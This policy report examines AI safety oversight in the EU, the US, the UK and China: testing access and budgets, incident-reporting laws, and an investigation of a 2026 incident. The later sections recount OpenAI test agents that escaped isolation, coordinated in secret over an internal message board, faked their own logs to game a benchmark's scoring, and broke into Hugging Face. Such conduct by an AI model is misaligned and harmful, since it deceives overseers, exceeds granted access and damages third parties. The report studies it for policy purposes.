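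Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, while California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists giving misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation among the grounds for a fine, so a developer can be fined heavily for obstructing an investigation even if nobody proves that its model is dangerous.

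The AI Office prefers to start with discussions, which the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and describes as its "first tool of choice". These began before the office could fine companies, and they continue. Developers may discuss a weakness more willingly in these talks than in a formal investigation, but the public learns little about what they agree to change.

### What the AI Office has done so far

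The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but she did not name the companies. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

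The August letters were an early step in a fairly long process. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

In September the Commission took a harder public line when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said it could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to a question about OpenAI's agents, one of which had escaped a test that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

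Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about that break-in and about Anthropic's models gaining access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews story. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, so they may be the ones Euractiv reported in August.

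Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that the Act's duties are tied to putting a model on the EU market, but both companies' models broke out during tests. If the AI Office can't investigate testing, it will have trouble supervising the stage where some of the most serious known failures have occurred.

The only formal steps reported so far are requests for information. The office has also set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Four months is too soon to expect many fines, but there is no public evidence yet that the office can find a serious fault that a developer has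 missed, or that it would order a popular model off the market.

The EU has amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026.

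The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the package was still under negotiation. The EU is therefore supervising these models well before most of its rules for high-risk uses apply.

### China and the EU compared

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| When do the authorities get involved? | Before a service opens to the public | From notification, which may come during training |
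| Can the developer launch without clearance? | No, if the service needs a filing | Yes |
| Which risks matter most? | Political and other prohibited content, discrimination, violations of rights | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| Who tests? | The developer, then provincial and national authorities | The developer and usually outside evaluators; the AI Office if it decides to |
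| What can the public see? | The test standard and a list of successful filings | The Act, the code, training-data summaries and some safety summaries |
| What happens if the developer falls short? | It corrects the problem and reapplies before launching | It may face further questions, orders, a fine or withdrawal of the model |

China checks models before release, but mainly to control content, which could often be corrected well enough afterward. The EU's rules cover the dangers that could be irreversible, but a developer can release a model before the AI Office has read its report. Neither system requires a developer to pass a government test for catastrophic risk before release.

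The two systems also differ in who is harmed when the regulator is slow. In China the developer loses sales while it waits, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate and gives officials considerable influence over its product. In the EU the model stays on the market while the AI Office gathers evidence, so the public bears more of the risk from delay. If an investigation takes a year, few people may still be using the model by the time the AI Office issues an order.

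Developers in China and the EU can read the main rules in advance, which OpenAI and Anthropic could not do in Washington in the summer of 2026. But outsiders see very little of how officials apply the rules. The CAC does not publish models' test scores or the names of services it rejected. Under the EU's code, developers send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A customer comparing two models could learn from their Chinese filing numbers only that both had passed, and the EU's system might not provide even that information.

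## What a tester needs: access, time, computing power and staff

The AI Office can require a developer to open a model for evaluation, but the number of faults testers find depends on how much of the model they can see, how long they have it, how much computing power they can use and how skilled they are. Public testers and independent researchers both face these limits.

### From the reply to the weights

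A language model converts a question into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. The final step gives each possible next word a probability, and the system uses these probabilities to choose each word of its reply. A tester with black-box access sees only the reply. With slightly more access, the tester also sees the probabilities, which show how close the model came to answering differently. Deeper access lets the tester examine the hidden layers between question and reply, which may hold information that does not appear in the reply. A tester with full white-box access can also retrain the model, for example to stop it from refusing requests, and measure how much someone who stole the weights could do with them.

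Testers with deeper access can find things that questioning a model alone may miss. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a contest in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only send the model questions did not.

Developers resist giving this kind of access because it could expose trade secrets or users' private data. People have used even ordinary access to work out features of a model's design, extract text from its training data and train rival models on its answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse information too sensitive even for that and give the auditors a summary.

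Some safety questions are about the company rather than the model. A tester can't learn from a model's answers whether the company protects its weights properly, or whether managers overruled staff who wanted to delay a release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to interview staff and see records of how the company makes decisions, trains models and allocates computing power. They warn that testing one component alone can give a misleading picture of the whole company.

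Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more non-public information and examines the company more broadly. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

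METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how limited inside access can be. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved. METR's was the only outside investigation of one of the year's most serious AI incidents.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

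Arguments about testing often focus on access to the model. Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford varied three resources together: how far an auditor could see into a model, how much data they could collect from it and how much computing power they had.

The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. For each task, they gave the probe a mix of resources, trained it on examples with known answers and scored it on examples it had not seen. They did this 64 times for every combination of resources on a grid, to allow for chance.

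On a plot of access against data, lines can join the combinations that score equally well, like contours on a map. If a line connects deep access and little data with shallow access and plenty of data, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the line runs parallel to the data axis, more data does not help.

The fairness task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

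For example, if a hiring model recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories. They pushed some towards large gaps and others towards small ones to give the probe a wide range.

In the manipulation task, a hypothetical dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. To make the switch hard to detect, the researchers chose the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task, and the probe had to classify each response as genuine or switched.

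The lying task used four open-weight language models, from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true. The model also received instructions, hidden from the probe, either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. Each model supplied roughly 5,000 or more transcripts, based on about 450 statements.

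The researchers scored the fairness probe by its average error. For the other two tasks they used AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random lie or manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the auditor could collect | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
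| Effect of more access | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rose by 0.08 with the model's raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first | Score rose by 0.13 with the last hidden layer and by 0.01 or less with each further one |
| Effect of more data | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes | Helped up to about 100 queries | Score rose by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
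| Effect of a larger probe | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest sizes | Score rose by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

### When one resource can replace another

Collecting more data can largely replace seeing inside a model when the model's answers already contain what the auditor needs. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of those answers, so the auditor mainly needs to collect enough of them. More queries reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by at most 0.03. With an error of 0.10, an auditor might report the hiring model's gap of 0.15 as 0.05. A company that wants to keep its model's workings secret could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries and computing power instead.

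More data or computing power cannot substitute for access if the answers contain no trace of the problem. When the probe for manipulation was given only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.50 however much of either it had, because a plausible false answer looks just like a true one. Access to the model's workings helped because a developer would find it harder to fake several layers of calculation than a single answer. But even with full access, the gains in the table add up to an average score of only about 0.7, so the probe was still often wrong.

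The lying task falls between these two. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, they scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With one hidden layer and all 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. The auditor needed only the layer closest to the output, which suggests that a developer could sometimes give a tester most of the benefit of white-box access without handing over the whole model.

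The trade-off between access and data also depended on the model. Using only the text of replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, and only for Mistral could more data make up for the missing layers. An access rule that works well for one company's model might therefore be too weak for another's.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. These included a model falsely claiming not to know the answer to a question from someone with harmful intentions, and a model contradicting its earlier description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made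 these results slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. This is a serious problem for using such detectors on frontier models, because the most worrying deception would be deception that nobody had asked for. An auditor with excellent access and a detector that scored 0.99 in trials could still miss deception of this kind.

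### The limits of simulated audits

The researchers could do this experiment only because they already knew the right answers. A real auditor does not have a set of labelled lies from the model being audited. The contour maps also plot the best of the 64 runs, as judged on the test examples, and a real auditor could not tell which run was best. But a better method might get more out of the same resources, so the results don't set an upper limit on what auditors can achieve.

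Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with only five input features. The lying task used much larger models, but they were told to lie as part of a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues also measured computing power narrowly, by the size of the probe. The largest probe in the lying task had about 30,000 parameters, which is trivial to run. Testing whether a frontier model can carry out a cyberattack requires running the model itself for long periods, so the finding that computing power added little to lie detection does not apply to such tests.

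Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify the access, data and computing power that an audit needs, instead of access alone. That seems right, and it would give regulators and companies more to bargain with. But it would be a mistake to write the study's exchange rates between these resources into law, since they differed even among four language models doing the same task.

### What a pass leaves open

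Finding a fault proves that it exists, but finding none is much weaker evidence that there are none. For example, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards even after the safeguards had been extensively tested.

Testers can easily underestimate what a model can do. Its performance depends on the tools and instructions around it, so they have to experiment to find the set-up in which it performs best. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that they must then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. A model may fail because a question is badly written, or succeed by trying every possible answer.

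A tester's computing budget also affects the result. In July 2026, AISI warned that cheap evaluations could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. A tester who can run ten attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 100 attempts, the chance is 87%. A criminal with a stolen credit card, or a government with its own data centre, may be able to run far more attempts than the tester.

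The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a model refuses 3,000 harmful requests in a row, its true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000, since a model that failed that often would have a 5% chance of refusing all 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At that rate, about 1,000 of every million harmful requests would succeed. This assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Attackers drop the wordings that fail and share the ones that work, so the true figure could be much higher.

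Time limits make testing harder. The American framework allows up to 30 days, and private evaluators have usually had a few weeks at most. In that time, testers have to learn how the model behaves, adapt their tests to it, run them, check the results and leave the developer time to fix what they found. If they find a fault on the 28th day, the developer may have to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model with a known problem. The less time testers have, the more they have to rely on methods they prepared for earlier models.

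A result also applies only to the version tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as expired once an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for quick changes, such as a new model configuration. This would be much more useful to customers than a dated certificate, but it would mean paying auditors all year.

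Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour under evaluation is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Testing is still useful. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and that its testers had got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues add that AISI and CAISI have found problems that developers then fixed before release. But if skilled testers find gaps every time, a small or inexperienced team that finds none has probably missed them.

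### Budgets and staff

Britain spends far more than the United States on testing AI models, although most of the companies it tests are American.

| | Money | Staff | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million to $11 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Part of a NIST programme with 93 posts | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| AISI | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 30 advanced models |
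| AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | 36 in its evaluation unit in August 2026 | Requests for information are the only formal steps reported |

The testing figures are not directly comparable, because CAISI may evaluate the same model more than once and one evaluation can be far more thorough than another.

*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's work on AI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a base of $11 million. IFP gets about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. All of these figures are small beside the budget of AISI, CAISI's British counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

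The administration's budget submission asks Congress to add $16 million to CAISI's funding, bringing it to $27 million, though *NIST Budget Update*, a later presentation by NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives a total of $28 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, which are also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

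The money would create 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expects the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year because recruitment takes time. With the increase, it aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to twelve by 2029. Without it, the target is four in 2027, rising to five by 2029. Those targets look optimistic, since ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

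IFP calculated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. That is close to what AISI already gets. A budget of $26 million would cover basic evaluations of new models for the most serious risks, but leave little capacity for work with industry or other countries. The administration has requested roughly enough for this minimal version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed how quickly models' hacking abilities were growing.

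IFP estimates that CAISI would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does. That figure is not a very useful target, because the cost of testing a model does not rise with the size of the country doing it. The $84 million estimate is more informative because it starts from particular tasks, but it may still be too low, because IFP assumes that the tests, once built, can run for many years without major updates. But Anthropic's best tests of research ability, for instance, were no longer very informative by August.

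IFP's estimate for computing power also seems modest. It budgets 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $6 million a year in the $84 million version. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It has to share these with other users, but it can run much larger experiments than its budget alone would allow.

Both institutes have been offered more money this year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for technical standards. AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT.

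CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff. ABC News reported that a director was hired and fired within days in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, and other staff have left. New posts will not help much if the centre cannot fill them or keep experienced testers.

The leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing power and staff, far more than public testers can. In a recent British deal, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about three times AISI's annual budget. Credits cost a company less than their face value to provide, but a public tester would have to pay roughly the list price for the same amount of use.

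A testing institute needs enough staff and computing power to look for faults that developers missed, even when several companies release models in the same month. It doesn't need to match a developer's spending, because it isn't building the model.

### Pay and shared facilities

The simplest remedy is to pay testers more. NIST's plan offers most of its new scientists and engineers $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP based its estimate on a salary of $195,200, then the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, or about $350,000 with overheads. It thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need higher salaries, which NIST could offer under special rules for scientific and other exceptional posts.

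Higher pay would cost little compared with the benefits. Paying 20 senior people an extra $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year, before overheads. Their pay probably still would not match what a leading developer could offer, but some people will accept less for public work if the gap is not too large. Higher pay would do less to address the other reasons people leave, such as the rapid changes of leadership at CAISI.

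IFP also suggests temporarily hiring people from outside government and borrowing staff from other agencies. This could bring in expertise quickly, but someone who expects to return to a developer may be reluctant to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry in either direction. These would protect testers' independence but reduce the already limited number of available experts.

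Shared computing facilities suit testing well because an institute needs a lot of computing power for a few weeks before a launch and less at other times. Countries with public supercomputers could copy Britain's arrangement. Using a developer's own computers can be cheaper still, and Anthropic has promised to supply some computing power for American government research. But a developer that supplies the computers can limit how many tests an institute runs, and may be able to see what it is testing. A public institute would be wise to keep enough computing power of its own for the most important tests.

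More of the existing public money could also go to testing. IFP points out that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of the agency's main research account, and that other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations. But moving money within NIST would be painful, because the 2027 request would cut the agency's overall budget by more than half, partly by ending one-off projects chosen by Congress, and expand only the AI programme. Quantum research would lose 32% and biotechnology 35%. Some of the biologists affected may be people CAISI needs to help it judge whether a model could assist in making a weapon.

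### Contractors

A government can also contract outside organisations to test models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres, organisations such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory that work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of working with the agencies that run the June order's classified tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

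The proposal would also separate the two jobs that the order gives the director of the NSA, setting the standard for a covered model and deciding which models meet it. The research centres would check the assessment, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' staff could catch technical mistakes, but they would still depend on the government for their income and might hesitate to criticise the agency that hired them.

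The Federation acknowledges that another layer of assessment would take time and money. Time may be the bigger problem when the review lasts 30 days at most. The centres could reduce the delay by working alongside the government's testers instead of checking their results afterwards. They would also recruit from the same pool of specialists as CAISI, AISI and the developers, so contracts would add capacity quickly only where the centres already had suitable staff.

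### Fees from industry

American drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of FDA reviews since 1992. The agency uses the money to hire reviewers and in return agrees to targets for how quickly it decides. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry.

A similar fee could easily pay for AI testing. If the five developers that have agreements with CAISI split the $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be less than 0.1%, but for one with $500 million, the level at which California's heavier duties begin, it would be 3.4%. A fee based on revenue would therefore be fairer than a flat one. It would also let the budget grow with the industry, without waiting for Congress to increase it.

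If developers pay a fee for testing, the testers may come to see them as customers. To help reduce this risk, developers should owe the same amount whether their models do well or badly, and should have no say in which staff or tests the money pays for. Voluntary contributions are riskier because a company can stop giving. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. IFP sees the foundation as a way to pay for fellowships and partnerships while public money still covers the core work, which seems a sensible division.

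Even a compulsory fee would give the industry some influence, because companies would want something in return. Drug makers got faster decisions, and AI developers would probably ask for the same. A promise to finish within two weeks could harm the quality of testing more than the extra staff improved it.

Fees also fit badly with voluntary testing. Drug companies pay because they need the FDA's approval, but AI developers can decline to work with CAISI. Charging only the developers that volunteer would give them a reason to stop, though Congress could instead charge every large developer whether or not it took part.

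## Monitoring, investigation and withdrawal after release

Some faults are too rare for any practical test to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million requests. A tester who sends it 3,000 requests has about a 0.3% chance of seeing this, but a service handling 100 million requests a day will produce about 100 cases daily. Someone then has to collect signs of trouble, pick out the serious ones, investigate the cause and act on what they find.

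### The comparison with drug safety

A clinical trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so drug regulators keep watching a medicine after they approve it. Doctors and patients in the United States can report suspected side effects to the FDA through its MedWatch programme, but this is mostly voluntary. Drug companies must tell the agency within 15 days of learning about a serious and unexpected side effect. FDA staff then look for illnesses that turn up more often than expected with a particular drug. They can check a suspicion against insurance claims and medical records for millions of people through a system called Sentinel, which doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

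Most side effects never reach the FDA's database. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from several countries in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, so 100 cases would produce about six reports. Doctors may not suspect the drug, or may be too busy to fill in the form. A handful of reports can still be enough to reveal a problem if the illness is unusual.

The developer of a hosted AI model has better data than a drug company in some ways. It can log every conversation, collect complaints from users and repeat its tests after each update. But the person who knows about a fault may not want to report it. A criminal who has persuaded a model to write malicious code has a reason to hide it, unlike a patient seeking help for liver damage. When an agent misbehaves on its own, the only record may be in the developer's logs. Under-reporting could therefore be even worse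 for AI than for drugs, and regulators have no equivalent of Sentinel to check for unreported faults.

### Who has to report, and how fast

Legal duties to report AI incidents are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California passed SB 53 that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

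| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act, models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the duty start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report? | Frontier developers | Large developers | Developers of these models |
| To whom? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
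| How fast? | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice allows two to 15 days |

According to the text of California's law on CounselStack, a legal database, developers must send the 24-hour report to an authority appropriate to the emergency, such as the police. Frontier developers of any size must report, but the law firm O'Melveny describes the penalties as applying to large ones.

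Members of the public can also report incidents, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Employees may be the most useful source, since they can see things that never reach a customer. The public can't request the reports, but the news site CalMatters (2025) reported that the state can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing its own report on incidents in 2027.

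The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Under the Code of Practice, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report. A separate reporting duty applies to high-risk uses of AI, as the European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance.

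### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not let anyone in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

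OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents discovered that they could leave messages in an internal system that supplied them with software. From July 8, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the program that scored their work. On July 11 these exchanges turned into an attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 agents took part.

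Hugging Face cut off the agents on July 13 and announced three days later that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

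About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available on July 9, the day after the message board appeared. A monitoring rule that applied only to released models would not have covered most of the agents.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman heads Fathom, a group that promotes licensed private auditors. The argument is largely right about Anthropic's break-ins, which nobody noticed for months. It is less convincing about OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack and made it public. But Hugging Face could not at first tell whose agents were responsible, and might have taken far longer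 to find out if OpenAI had kept quiet.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

California decided that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. *Labor Code section 1107* (California Legislature), the law's chapter on whistleblowers, lists these forms in nearly the same words as the chapter on reporting.

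One form is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to harm such as death or injury. This did not happen at Hugging Face. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The break-in fell far below these thresholds. The law also covers loss of control of a model, which describes the break-in well, but only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

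The remaining form is a closer match. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents tried hard to fake the records of their own actions, and sometimes succeeded on a small scale. They did this during an evaluation, but it was designed to test hacking, so the exception may not apply. Someone could reasonably argue that hundreds of agents working together to deceive their developer and attack another company showed an increased risk of catastrophe. But people could disagree about what counts as "materially increased", and the developer is the first to decide whether its incident qualifies.

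SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined reportable incidents more broadly. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and its examples included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). New York's shorter deadline would probably not have helped much even if it had been in force, because the amended act largely follows California's approach.

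The EU's rules fit the case better. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", which DLA Piper (2025) lists among the Act's vague or undefined terms, but the Code of Practice specifically mentions cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One uncertain case is an attack by a model that had never been on the EU market.

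California's definition depends too much on how badly an incident turned out. Whether anyone gets hurt when an agent breaks into a computer depends largely on whose computer it is. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system, even if the damage is slight. The state would have to spend time sorting through more reports, but it would learn about dangerous behaviour before somebody died from it.

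### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The agreement limited them to seven questions. They could examine which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how far they collaborated. OpenAI also asked them to consider whether the benchmark had contributed. They could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its plans to prevent a repeat were adequate. Agents had also compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but this was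 outside the agreed period.

The investigators could not run the internal model that most of the agents had used. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again in a similar situation.

They had better access to records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set. By the end, the researchers thought they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

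Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no case of it lying but were not confident they would have caught one. Agents had also faked entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

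OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but any investigator who depends on companies' invitations will have the same worry.

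The investigation was still very useful because it showed that hiding the test answers more carefully would not have prevented the break-in. Freedman and Hadfield, writing before it was published, described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would check how they had got the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

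### What a public investigator could have demanded

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, decides what to investigate without needing an airline's invitation. It can inspect premises and equipment and subpoena documents and testimony. It publishes its findings and recommendations but cannot fine anyone.

A similar body for AI could have traced the Hugging Face case back past July 13 to the spring, when OpenAI's agents first began setting up unauthorised message boards. It could have taken records directly from OpenAI's systems instead of asking for them, and required the company to make the internal model available in a secure environment. It could also have examined OpenAI's safeguards and published its conclusions without the company's consent.

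According to The Decoder, METR says that for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. At OpenAI, METR was able to interview staff and read most of the relevant transcripts.

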